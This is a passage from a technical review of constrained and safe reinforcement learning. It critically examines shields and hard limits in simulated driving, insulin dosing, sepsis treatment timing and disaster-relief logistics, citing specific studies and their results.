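Equal shares can also be unnecessarily strict. The relief vehicle starts with 4 units of fuel for three days, so its first threshold is 4/3. A long trip might need 3 units, so the shield blocks it on the first day. Even a policy that plans around the shield can guarantee only 7 loads, for instance by making a short trip, waiting a day and then making a long trip. Checking only that each trip fits the remaining fuel is just as safe and allows an average of 9 loads.

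The tests compared the same trained policy with and without the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each under four levels of traffic change. The shield cut the mean collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. The reduction ranged from 84% to 96% across tasks and varied more across traffic levels. In the merging task, the rate fell from 10% to 0.05% in steady traffic, but only from 2.54% to 1.98% at the highest level of change.

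These results support shielding in general more than this particular threshold, because the tests did not include a shield with a fixed threshold. The tests also did not measure how often a run exceeded its budget. The shield's cost measures closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road, so a run can stay within budget and still end in a collision. The tables may also contain an error, because shielded merging has the same collision rate, proximity risk and standard deviations, to four decimal places, at the two highest levels of change.

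### Relevance to dosing and logistics

Robots in benchmark tests can practise far more than any hospital could allow a dosing program to practise on patients. The SB-TRPO tests used 20 million training steps, which would take about 2,280 patient-years if a dosing program made one decision per hour. A method that learns to avoid a hazard by running into it thousands of times also could not be trained that way on patients. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or under controlled conditions, so they judge only the final policy.

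Hazards are also easier to recognise in benchmarks than in medicine. A robot's sensors detect where the obstacles are, and touching one has an immediate cost. An insulin dose may cause harm hours later, and a patient's sensitivity to it is partly hidden. Patients also vary, unlike simulated cars of the same type. Some benchmark budgets have no practical meaning. In their Safety Gym tests, for example, Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of a policy trained without any limit.

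In other respects, dosing and logistics can be easier. The program directly controls how much of a drug it gives, so a simple mask can enforce a lifetime dose limit regardless of how a trained network would behave on Point Goal. However, the benchmark does not test the choice of good combinations of loads and routes for many vehicles, which is a major difficulty in logistics.

The failures are probably more informative than the successes. If an agent trained with a method still touches visible hazards in a third of episodes after 20 million steps, there is little reason to rely on that method alone to prevent low blood glucose. Success on a robot task shows that the optimisation can work, but it is no evidence of how a patient's body would respond.

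## Tests on simulated patients

### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

For nearly two decades, diabetes researchers have had a simulator, developed by the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, that models how the body absorbs a drug slowly and responds to it hours later. Robot benchmarks do not model these delays. Since 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the simulator's version for type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin dosing. Developers can go from the simulator to a study in people, but the human study is still required.

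The simulator is mechanistic, meaning that its equations describe known processes such as digestion, the release of glucose by the liver and the uptake of insulin from under the skin. A virtual patient is a set of values for the parameters in these equations. Insulin, for example, passes through two compartments under the skin:

$$\dot I_1=u-(k_{a1}+k_d)\,I_1,\qquad \dot I_2=k_d\,I_1-k_{a2}\,I_2.$$

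Here $u$ is the rate of injection, $I_1$ is newly injected insulin, $I_2$ is insulin that has moved on to the second compartment, and the dots denote rates of change. Insulin enters the blood at the rate $k_{a1}I_1+k_{a2}I_2$, so even an instantaneous dose arrives gradually, and further equations model the delay in its effect on glucose.

This delay is the first reason insulin is a hard case. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) reports that the effect of rapid-acting insulin peaks 90 to 120 minutes after the dose. Suppose that one unit eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and that a simple rule aims for 140. At a reading of 240, the rule gives 2 units, which is correct. Half an hour later the reading is still 230, so the rule gives another 1.8 units. Together the two doses lower glucose by 190 mg/dL, to 50. Clinicians call this "insulin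 stacking". Nobody can take the second dose back, and the only quick remedy is to eat.

The two directions of error also differ in danger. Low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within minutes, whereas moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years. A standard risk index reflects this by giving a glucose reading $G$, in mg/dL, the score

$$r=10\left[1.509\left((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2.$$

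The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL. It is about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL, so a reading 20 mg/dL below the normal range counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

### Eight algorithms on patients they had not seen

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used a modified version of this simulator to test whether a policy that is safe for one patient is also safe for others. They simulated three conditions (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without a pump) in children, adolescents and adults, giving nine groups of ten virtual patients. For each group, they trained eight algorithms on only the first patient and tested the resulting policies on the other nine for seven simulated days. They averaged each result over three training runs.

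Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a meal or a bolus, a single dose of insulin taken for a meal or to correct a high reading. Background insulin stays fixed. The policy's inputs are readings from a noisy glucose sensor, the amount of bolus insulin still active, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which real patients cannot always supply. Training took five million steps, equivalent to more than 47 years of one patient's life. The constraint limited the average safety cost of a simulated day.

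The simulator also rejects any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, allows at most eight boluses a day and requires an hour between them. So the "unshielded" policies in this study already had protection against the crudest forms of stacking. But these limits only restrict actions, so glucose can still fall too low an hour after a permitted dose.

The table gives time in range and the mean risk index, averaged over all groups. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO were described earlier. RCPO also subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, and the other methods build the limit on average cost into their updates in various ways.

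| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
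| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On the training patient, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time with a risk index below 5. On unseen patients, none of the seven met either threshold. Their ranking by time in range hardly changed, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 6.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

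PCPO, which projects each updated policy back towards the average limit, is the exception because it never learned to control glucose. Kwon and colleagues call this a training failure, and PCPO's small gain on new patients is not evidence of robustness. They tuned only the learning rates of each algorithm, so PCPO might do better with other settings.

Unsurprisingly, a policy trained on one patient does worse on others. Kwon and colleagues deliberately used a single training patient to imitate a shortage of patient data. Training on many varied patients might narrow the gap, but the experiment did not test this. Seven different methods of enforcing a limit on average cost all failed to carry over to other patients, and by similar amounts. The limit applied to costs under the training patient's physiology, and changing the optimiser could not add information about other patients' physiology.

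### A shield with fixed rules

Kwon and colleagues then added two kinds of shield to the trained policies. The simpler one imitates safety features of commercial insulin pumps and has three rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and makes the patient eat, for example 15 grams of carbohydrate.
- Below 100 and falling, it blocks any bolus.
- Above 250, it forces a correction dose, provided that less than 2 units of insulin are still active.

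The following results are for type 1 diabetes. The second shield, which forecasts glucose, is included for comparison.

| Policy | Shield | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 12.43% | 0.34% | 81.7% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 1.83% | 7.11% | 82.7% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Forecast | 5.52% | 0.17% | 86.9% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 13.33% | 1.99% | 78.7% | 5.5 |
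| PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed rules | 3.47% | 14.17% | 73.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Forecast | 4.04% | 2.39% | 85.8% | 3.9 |

(The event rates and time in range do not add up to 100%, so the event rates are not simply the remaining shares of time.)

The fixed rules prevented most low-glucose events but caused many more high ones. The rules react to the current reading, but glucose responds late. A forced correction at 250 can overshoot and cause a low. The shield then makes the patient eat, which pushes glucose up again and produces large swings. For CPO, the standard deviation of glucose rose from 27.6% of the mean without a shield to 36.4% with the fixed rules.

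Kwon and colleagues regard the fixed rules as a failure because the risk index got worse, but that judgement depends on what the limit is for. The fixed rules were better than the forecasting shield at limiting low glucose for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes, and in 21 of 24 comparisons across the three diabetes settings. A patient who lives alone and can no longer feel a low coming on might reasonably prefer them. Neither shield came close to eliminating lows in type 1 diabetes.

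### A shield that forecasts glucose

The second shield uses a neural network to predict how glucose will develop over the next two hours. The network has learned a set of typical glucose curves, and it fits a weighted mixture of them to each patient's recent data. The shield takes the boluses that the policy considers most likely, combines each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each combination. What happens next depends on three thresholds:

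- The clinical limit is 70 mg/dL, and anything lower counts as low glucose.
- If the forecast falls below 80 at any point in the two hours, the shield penalises the action. The extra 10 mg/dL allow for errors in the forecast. There is a similar margin below the upper limit of 180.
- If current glucose is below 60, the shield ignores the forecast, strongly favours eating and penalises all insulin.

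The gains were largest for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.2 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 8.1, and low-glucose events became rarer for all eight algorithms. The paper's text also describes a consistent fall in high-glucose events, but its figures show a slight rise for four of the eight. The shield could not help PCPO because it only reweights what the policy proposes, and PCPO's proposals were poor.

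The forecasts make the shield slow. A test of CPO that took 11 seconds without a shield took 34 with the fixed rules and 346 with forecasts. This is probably fast enough for a decision every five minutes. A more important result is that the forecasting shield corrected 29% of CPO's decisions, which is too many for the policy to be run without the shield.

The main tests assumed that patients always follow the advice. When simulated patients accepted only half of the recommendations, time in range with the forecasting shield fell from 84.4% to 80.7% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 83.4% to 80.8% for CPO. These figures are somewhat inflated because Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty strengths in this test and reported the one with the best time in range.

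### How much the probability bound guarantees

Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound for the forecasting shield. Let $G_\tau$ be the true glucose at time $\tau$ after an action and $\hat G_\tau$ the forecast. They call the predictor reliable if, for any action,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\max_{\tau}\,(\hat G_\tau-G_\tau)\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\alpha,$$

so that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high during the two hours. Now set the shield's threshold at $70+\varepsilon$. If a permitted action has a forecast that stays above this threshold, and the forecast is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, then true glucose stays above 70. The theorem concludes that any permitted action keeps glucose above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

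With a threshold of 80, $\varepsilon$ is 10 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues justify this margin as about twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. But the errors they report on a separate test set, broken down by age and type of diabetes, are much larger. Even after the network has adapted to the individual patient, the mean absolute error is 13 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. It exceeds the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. Some of those errors are underestimates, which do no harm here. Still, the average error for children with type 1 diabetes is three times the margin, so $\alpha$ is unlikely to be small for them, and the bound may be true but guarantee very little.

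There is also a problem with the theorem's wording. The proof shows that the probability of the shield permitting an action *and* the action causing a low is at most $\alpha$. This is useful, but it does not bound the probability that a permitted action causes a low. Suppose a dose would take a patient's glucose down to 60 mg/dL, and the forecast is accurate in 95% of cases and 25 mg/dL too high in the other 5%. This predictor is reliable with $\alpha=0.05$. The shield penalises the dose when the forecast is 60 and permits it when the forecast is 85, so the patient has a low every time the shield permits the dose.

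Penalised actions also remain possible. The shield multiplies their probability by $e^{-5}$, $e^{-10}$ or $e^{-15}$, depending on the algorithm, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a policy puts 99% of its probability on a dangerous dose and 1% on a safe one, the mildest penalty still leaves a 40% chance of the dangerous dose, and the middle one leaves 0.4%. Since the shield makes forecasts only for the policy's most probable doses, penalising all of them shifts probability towards unchecked doses. A mask that set the probability of flagged actions to zero would rule those actions out, but it would still shift probability towards unchecked doses.

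Kwon and colleagues switch off the forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors near the boundary made the shield repeatedly recommend carbohydrates. Below 70, the simulator rejects boluses anyway. But from 70 to 80, a patient close to the limit can receive insulin with no check on its effect except a fixed rule that discourages larger doses. The bound does not apply in this range, where it would be most useful.

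Finally, the bound covers one action for two hours. A dose is only reaching its peak effect by then, so the lowest glucose may come after the forecast ends. A day also has twelve such periods, and their risks add up, so keeping the daily risk to 5% would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.4% in each.

The shield still seems useful, since low-glucose events in type 1 diabetes became rarer for every algorithm. But the evidence for it comes from the simulation rather than the theorem, and the simulation may overstate the benefit. The predictor was trained on the same simulator used to test it, so it learned from the same kind of physiology it was tested on. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

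### Harm between clinical decisions

The diabetes policies make a decision every five minutes. In intensive care, assessments may be hours apart, and a patient who is within safe limits at two consecutive assessments can be outside them in between. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its policy chooses the treatment and the time of the next assessment together, with at most $K$ assessments in total. A joint chance constraint requires the patient's condition to stay within the safe region throughout treatment with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

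The method keeps a safety buffer that grows with the time until the next assessment. Let $g(x)\le 0$ mean that a patient in state $x$ is safe. At each assessment, with the next one due after a time $\Delta$, the policy must satisfy

$$g(x)+L\left(\frac{e^{|\lambda|\Delta}-1}{|\lambda|}\,b+\gamma\,e^{|\lambda|\Delta}\,\overline W\right)\le 0$$

with high probability. The bracket bounds how far the patient's state can move in the meantime. In it, $b$ is the initial drift, $\lambda$ describes how fast deviations grow, and $\gamma\overline W$ allows for random disturbances. $L$ converts movement of the state into a change in $g$.

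In the simplest case, with no disturbances and no growth, the bracket is just $b\Delta$. The experiments set a limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. If lactate can rise by at most 0.5 mmol/L per hour, a patient may be left for four hours only if the reading is 6.5 or less, and for two hours only if it is 7.5 or less, so sicker patients have to be reassessed sooner.

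The proof bounds the probability of failure over the whole treatment by adding up the probabilities for each interval. In each interval, the disturbances may exceed $\overline W$ or the buffered condition may fail, each with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The total over $K$ intervals is at most $2K\varepsilon$, so setting $\varepsilon=\alpha/(2K)$ keeps it at or below $\alpha$. With eight assessments and $\alpha=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.3%. Such a small $\varepsilon$ can require a very large buffer. If we know only the mean square of the disturbances, $\overline W$ has to be about 18 times their root mean square.

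Unlike the average-cost methods, the theorem covers every moment between assessments. It assumes that the assessment reveals the patient's full state and that valid bounds on drift and growth are available. In practice such bounds are not available, so Wang and colleagues propose estimating the buffer from recorded changes between one assessment and the next. This estimate can miss the kind of hidden harm the method is meant to prevent, because if lactate rises and falls back between two assessments, the recorded change is close to zero. The experiments use one constant buffer, because a variable one made training unstable, and find the policy with CPO and PCPO, which limit an average cost. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to the tested programs only if the constant buffer is large enough and the optimiser meets the constraint.

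With eight assessments, the results were as follows. CPO and PCPO include the safety constraint, while SAC and TRPO ignore it.

| Algorithm | Safe runs, equal intervals | Safe runs, chosen intervals | Mean lactate, equal intervals | Mean lactate, chosen intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.6% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| PCPO | 4.6% | 99.6% | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| SAC | 0% | 25.8% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| TRPO | 0.2% | 3.2% | 8.5 | 9.8 |

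The constraint and the choice of timing worked almost perfectly together, but neither was enough alone. PCPO failed on diabetes but did well here, which supports the view that its failure there came from training. Both policies were safe, but CPO's treatment was better. By the paper's measure, CPO intensified treatment appropriately in 88% of cases, compared with only 16% for PCPO.

"Safe" also has a narrow meaning in these results. The safety rate counts violations only from hour 20 onwards, although the theorem covers the whole treatment. All 500 runs per method use the same simulated patient, so the 100% rate doesn't show whether safety varies between patients. The limit is also very permissive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors consider lactate above 2 mmol/L abnormal and associate values above 4 with significantly higher mortality, so a policy with a mean of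 6.2 would alarm them. Differences in SOFA, a score of organ failure, were modest, at 7.85 for CPO with chosen intervals and 8.15 with equal ones.

### Patient models learned from records

The sepsis patient is a different kind of model from the UVA/Padova patients. Its behaviour comes from a neural network fitted to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The same group describes this kind of construction in more detail in its companion benchmark, *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), whose constraint on the mean cost per decision served as an example earlier. MedGym's patients are hybrids of a simplified physiological equation and a learned correction. For lactate the physiological part is

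$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Lac}}{dt}=k_7\,\mathrm{Vaso}+k_8\,h(\mathrm{SpO_2})-k_9\,[\mathrm{Lac}]^+-k_{10}\,\mathrm{Fluid},$$

where Vaso is the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels), $h(\mathrm{SpO_2})$ grows as blood oxygen falls, and $[\mathrm{Lac}]^+$ is lactate in excess of its average. A neural network then corrects the equation to fit one patient's record, and the benchmark contains 770 such patients.

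The form of the equation matters because a policy will exploit it. In this equation fluid always lowers lactate, and in a similar one it improves oxygen levels. In reality, too much fluid can collect in the lungs and make breathing worse. The neural correction can learn this only if it appears in the patient's record, which covers only the treatment the patient received. MedGym's documentation accordingly describes it as a research benchmark, not a validated "digital twin". The UVA/Padova simulator is also only a model, but its equations are based on decades of physiological experiments, whereas each MedGym patient has about 50,000 parameters fitted to a single hospital stay.

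MedGym uses the stricter lactate threshold of 4 mmol/L. At each decision, it counts how many of the three criteria for lactate, blood oxygen and vasopressor dose the patient violates. The mean count must not exceed 0.1. With 20 decisions in 96 hours, this allows an average of two violations per run. Violations between decisions are not counted, so a policy that picks its own decision times could lower its count by deciding when the patient is within the limits.

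The benchmark measures the share of time with safe lactate separately. For 70 held-out patients, a Lagrangian policy trained on the individual patient's own model kept lactate below 4 for 97.5% of the time with equal intervals and 96.0% with chosen intervals. For a policy trained on the whole population, the figures were 89.2% and 89.4%, which left lactate above the threshold for about ten hours per patient. Choosing the timing therefore did not reliably improve safety when the constraint applied to an average at decision points. The buffer, or some other difference in the set-up, probably produced much of the large improvement in the sepsis experiment.

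The individual policies serve as a best case, since no hospital has a fitted model of a new patient on arrival. The population policies fall short of them because a policy for many patients fits individuals imperfectly. Kwon and colleagues found a similar gap in diabetes, where a policy for one patient failed to suit many.

MedGym also includes acute hypotension, where the main drug is again a vasopressor. Its patient models come from synthetic records that a neural network generated to imitate MIMIC-III. The goal is to keep mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg. The constrained cost covers excessive pressure, high lactate, low urine output and low oxygen, but low pressure, the condition being treated, counts only in the reward. On ten held-out patients, the population policies kept pressure at or above 65 mmHg only about 53% of the time. With individual models, choosing the timing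 raised this share from 78% to 96%.

MedGym's sepsis simulations put a hard cap on the dose rate at each step by clipping every action to a fixed range. This limit is easy to enforce because the program controls the dose rate completely. None of these simulations has a cumulative dose limit like the one for doxorubicin.

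## Tests on simulated relief operations

In a relief operation, planners repeatedly decide where to send stock, vehicles and crews. Most of the limits on these decisions are physical or legal. A depot cannot issue more water than it holds, a truck has a maximum load, a drone has to return before its battery runs out, and a driver may work only so many hours. A program that is given these limits can rule out every plan that exceeds them.

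A limit on how long a community can go without water is harder to enforce because it constrains an outcome. After a severe earthquake, there may be no plan that reaches everyone in time.

### Deprivation cost

Many planning models therefore give waiting a "deprivation cost", a measure of the harm people suffer while they lack something essential. It grows faster than the waiting time because the third day without water is far worse than the first. Suppose one plan gets water to two villages after 36 hours, while another supplies one village at once and the other after 72 hours. The mean wait is 36 hours under both plans. If the harm to a village after $t$ hours is $2^{t/12}-1$, the total harm is $7+7=14$ under the first plan and $0+63=63$ under the second. If the harm were proportional to $t^2$ instead, the second plan would be only twice as bad as the first. The choice of curve is a judgement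 about suffering, and it can determine which plan ranks best.

Adding up such costs still lets one community's suffering offset another's. On the steeper curve, ten villages that each wait 36 hours have a total cost of 70, more than the 63 for one village that waits 72 hours. A planner that minimises the total would therefore leave one village without water for three days to spare the other ten any wait. A hard limit of 48 hours would forbid that plan. In *CoRe-MARL*, Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026) credit Gutjahr and Fischer with showing in 2018 that minimising total deprivation cost does not adequately account for inequity. Gutjahr and Fischer proposed correcting the total with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This correction penalises unequal suffering more heavily but does not limit how long any one community waits.

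### Trucks, drones and scarce stock

*The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2023) uses deprivation cost in a model for allocating scarce supplies among districts over time, with uncertain supply and demand. The journal version, *The Stochastic Dynamic Postdisaster Inventory Allocation Problem* (2025), reports that drones reduced combined transport and deprivation costs by 16 to 20% and the maximum deprivation time by 19 to 40%, while the share of demand covered stayed about the same.

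The longest wait is the more useful figure here because it describes the worst-served people. If it had been 72 hours, these reductions would cut it to between 43 and 58 hours, which might or might not meet a 48-hour limit. The deprivation cost discourages long waits without forbidding them. The percentages also measure the benefit of having drones, so they do not show how much a learned policy improves on a simpler one.

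A related study by the same group deals with uncertain travel times. *Instances of "Reinforcement learning for humanitarian relief distribution with trucks and UAVs"* (Van Steenbergen, 2023) describes its test cases, which include standard routing problems with scattered or clustered destinations and two historical disasters. *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning* (Jin, 2025) reports that the learned policies performed better and more robustly than fixed plans. The University of Twente's *Drones accelerate and improve humanitarian aid delivery during disasters* adds that drones are most effective for the hardest-to-reach 10 to 20% of places.

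### Equity as one goal among several

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning approach for resource allocation in humanitarian logistics*, represent efficiency, effectiveness and equity as three separate costs. They use Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Jin reports that Q-learning outperformed a traditional heuristic and dynamic programming. Dynamic programming finds the exact optimum if it has time to finish, so Q-learning can beat it only on speed. Because the model treats equity as a cost, a large enough saving on delivery can outweigh it. Ahmad, Tayyab and Habib, in *An enhanced deep reinforcement learning approach*, pursue the same three goals in distributing relief goods, particularly in the first 72 hours after a disaster.

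In Milani (2023), a mask stops Q-learning from choosing actions that have become invalid under several constraints whose effects carry over to later steps. Q-learning worked with the mask, but a greedy rule that looks only one step ahead offered the best balance between performance and computing time. A mask needs no learning and can block invalid actions just as well for a greedy rule.

Jin simulates 15 collection centres, 5 warehouses and 10 places that need relief kits. The policy decides only which centres and warehouses to open. The simulator draws the shipments at random, then scales them down if a place would receive more than it needs. No single shipment can exceed a warehouse's stock, except that an empty warehouse may still send one kit. Several shipments together can exceed the stock, and the warehouse then buys the missing kits at a penalty, so the simulator discourages going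 over the stock limit but does not prevent it.

Jin measures equity by the average share of demand met, which does not show how evenly the kits were spread. In a variant with only 5 collection centres and 15 places in need, this average stayed below about 0.75. An average of 0.73 could mean that 11 places got everything they needed and 4 got nothing, and Jin does not report the share met at the worst-served place. The trained policy met more demand than three conventional optimisation methods, but two of those methods scored slightly higher on the reward the policy was trained to maximise, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning optimises better.

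### Sharing supplies after a hurricane

Chowdhury and colleagues study six relief centres that receive perishable supplies and can send them to each other. Every day, each centre divides its stock between local service, a reserve and shipments to the other five. It has data on its own stock and demand, but little information about the other centres beyond how much of their demand they met the day before.

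The model builds the physical limits into the actions. A centre chooses shares of its stock that add up to one, so it can never send more than it has. If the planned shipments exceed the daily shipping limit, the model scales them all down in proportion. With a limit of 10 tonnes, a plan to send 12 tonnes to one centre and 8 to another becomes 6 and 4. The model discards stock that exceeds a centre's storage capacity or has passed its seven-day shelf life.

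Equity appears only in the reward. If $q_{\min}$ is the share of demand met at the worst-served centre, $E$ the average distance of the centres from their mean, and $Q$ the share of all demand met, the reward for a day is

$$R=2\,q_{\min}-3E-4\max(0,\;0.6-Q).$$

The reward gives no direct credit for raising $Q$ above 0.6, and it can be higher when food is wasted. Suppose six centres of equal size each meet 60% of their demand, which gives a reward of 1.2. If five of them then improve to 90% while the sixth stays at 60%, nobody is worse off, but $E$ rises to 0.083 and the reward falls to 0.95, so the policy would receive a higher reward if the five centres threw the extra food away.

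Chowdhury and colleagues trained two policies, MAPPO and IPPO, for 30,000 simulated 20-day emergencies. MAPPO trains the centres together with access to every centre's records, but each centre acts on its own information afterwards. IPPO trains them separately. They compared these policies with no sharing and with two simple rules. Under both rules, a centre meets local demand first and then sends out what is left, either in equal shares or in proportion to the other centres' shortfalls the day before.

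The most realistic test simulates Hurricane Ian, which hit southwest Florida in September 2022. It covers six counties with one relief centre each, and neither learned policy had been trained on this storm.

| Policy | Demand met overall | Demand met at worst-served centre | Average distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 72.6% | 27.6% | 24.5 points |
| Surplus in equal shares | 74.9% | 41.9% | 17.7 points |
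| Surplus by need | 74.6% | 35.3% | 20.3 points |
| IPPO | 63.0% | 35.8% | 14.5 points |
| MAPPO | 68.6% | 45.4% | 12.6 points |

MAPPO did best for the worst-served centre, but equal sharing achieved about 80% of MAPPO's improvement over no sharing there and also raised the total demand met. Compared with equal sharing, MAPPO scored 3.5 points higher at the worst-served centre but 6.3 points lower overall. It also met less total demand than no sharing. The threshold of 0.6 in the reward probably explains part of this loss. In the tests on invented disasters, MAPPO's advantage over equal sharing at the worst-served centre was smaller and not statistically significant.

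MAPPO raised the share of demand met in Charlotte, the most affected county, from 34.8% without sharing to 55.1%, but lowered it in Lee, which had a surplus, from 91.8% to 76.6%. The two simple rules lowered Lee's share only to 86.0%. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend explicit limits on how far service at a donor centre may fall. A mask could enforce such a limit on each day's shipments, for example by allowing a centre to ship only after it has met 85% of local demand. It could not guarantee 85% on a day when the centre's own stock is too low.

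The figure for the worst-served centre is the lowest share on each day, averaged over 20 days. The lowest share may belong to a different centre each day, and the average can hide a day with no service at all. The model also does not carry unmet demand over to the next day, so a family that gets nothing on Monday does not add to Tuesday's need. A centre that meets half of its demand every day has the same average service as one that meets all of it every second day. The reward therefore cannot reflect how long anyone has waited, which a deprivation cost is meant to measure.

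### Emergency dispatch in Rivers State

In *OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025), a program chooses which of 184 emergency facilities in Rivers State, Nigeria, should respond to an incident. A mask removes facilities of the wrong type and those with no road connection to the incident. In the simulation, every facility always has enough ambulances, beds and staff, and travel times are fixed.

In a test on unseen cases, the trained policy chose the fastest facility for every solvable incident. A rule that picked the geographically nearest facility was right only 63% of the time and added an average delay of 17 minutes. But the policy's input already includes how much slower each facility is than the best one. A program could get the same perfect score by choosing the facility with a delay of zero, so the test provides little evidence about the value of learning.

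The perfect score also covers only 197 of the 500 unseen incidents. The other 303 had no solution in the simulation, and a mask cannot help with those because it only stops the dispatcher from choosing impossible routes. Some may have happened in places that no suitable facility can reach. Others may reflect errors in the road map, since Tonwe found disconnected roads in the data.

Tonwe describes the reward as equitable. For facility $j$ it is

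$$r=1-\alpha\,(t_j-t^*),$$

where $t_j$ is the travel time, $t^*$ is the shortest possible time for that incident, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for delay. A village an hour from the nearest hospital gives the full reward of 1 if help takes an hour, and so does a city street where help takes five minutes. The reward prevents the program from neglecting remote places to improve an average, but it does not shorten their unavoidable waits.

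Tonwe maps response times by local government area, showing which areas are badly served, and calculates how much new facilities would help. In Ahoada West, five new fire stations would cut the average response time from 60 minutes to 9. In such places, building stations would shorten response times far more than any improvement in dispatching.

### Ambulance placement with minimum and maximum numbers

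Most ambulance services have too few vehicles to cover every area equally well, and they may want a minimum number at each base so that no district loses its cover. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate 32 ambulances and 25 bases in a city of 14 by 7 kilometres. Every half hour, the policy sets the number of ambulances $a_k$ assigned to each base $k$, subject to

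$$\sum_{k=1}^{25}a_k=32,\qquad m_k\le a_k\le M_k,$$

where $m_k$ and $M_k$ are the minimum and maximum for that base. The method also allows limits for whole regions.

The tests compare three ways to enforce limits on allocations. Constrained Projection lets the network output an invalid allocation, which is penalised during training, but carries out the nearest valid one. Constrained Softmax builds the limits into the last layer of the network, but works only for some combinations of limits. Approximate OptLayer also builds them into the network, and handles any limits on bases and nested regions.

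The third method corrects the total by changing every base's allocation by the same amount. If this puts a base outside its limits, the method sets that base to the nearest limit and repeats the correction for the rest. Suppose three bases share 10 ambulances, each base must have between 2 and 5, and the network outputs 5, 5 and 2, which is two too many. Taking two thirds of an ambulance from each base would leave the third with only 1.33, so the method sets it at 2. It then takes one from each of the others, which gives 4, 4 and 2. A later step rounds any fractions to whole ambulances within the limits.

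The score is the number of incidents per day that an ambulance reached within 10 minutes. The baseline is a fixed placement made by adding ambulances one by one wherever each helps most. It ignores the limits for each base.

| Demand | Fixed placement | Constrained Projection | Constrained Softmax | Approximate OptLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable daily pattern | 342.9 | 342.1 | 339.4 | 341.2 |
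| With random surges | 309.3 | 316.5 | 312.3 | 353.2 |

Learning brought no benefit when demand was predictable. When demand surged, Approximate OptLayer reached 44 more incidents a day in time than the fixed placement, a gain of 14%. All three learned policies obeyed the limits, so obeying them did not guarantee a good allocation. Bhatia and colleagues did not include a simple rule that moves ambulances towards recent calls, so part of the gain may come just from being able to move ambulances during the day.

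The guarantee covers only how many ambulances are assigned to each base, so a base with a minimum of one can still be empty while its ambulance is out on a call or on its way from another base. The score is a total for the whole city, so reaching one more call in the centre offsets missing one in a district where help is always late. There are no separate results for the worst-served zone.

### The disaster studies behind the case for hard limits

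McMahan and Zhu cite three works when they name disaster relief as a field where limits must hold at every moment. *Disaster City Digital Twin* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a vision for combining data collection, network analysis and game-theoretic decision-making in disaster management. *UAV autonomous target search based on deep reinforcement learning* (2019) aims to let a drone find its own path to a target. The third is a 2019 conference abstract by Tsai and colleagues on dispatching emergency vehicles and rescue teams during a flood. The three works show research interest in learned decisions for disasters but offer little evidence about methods for hard limits.

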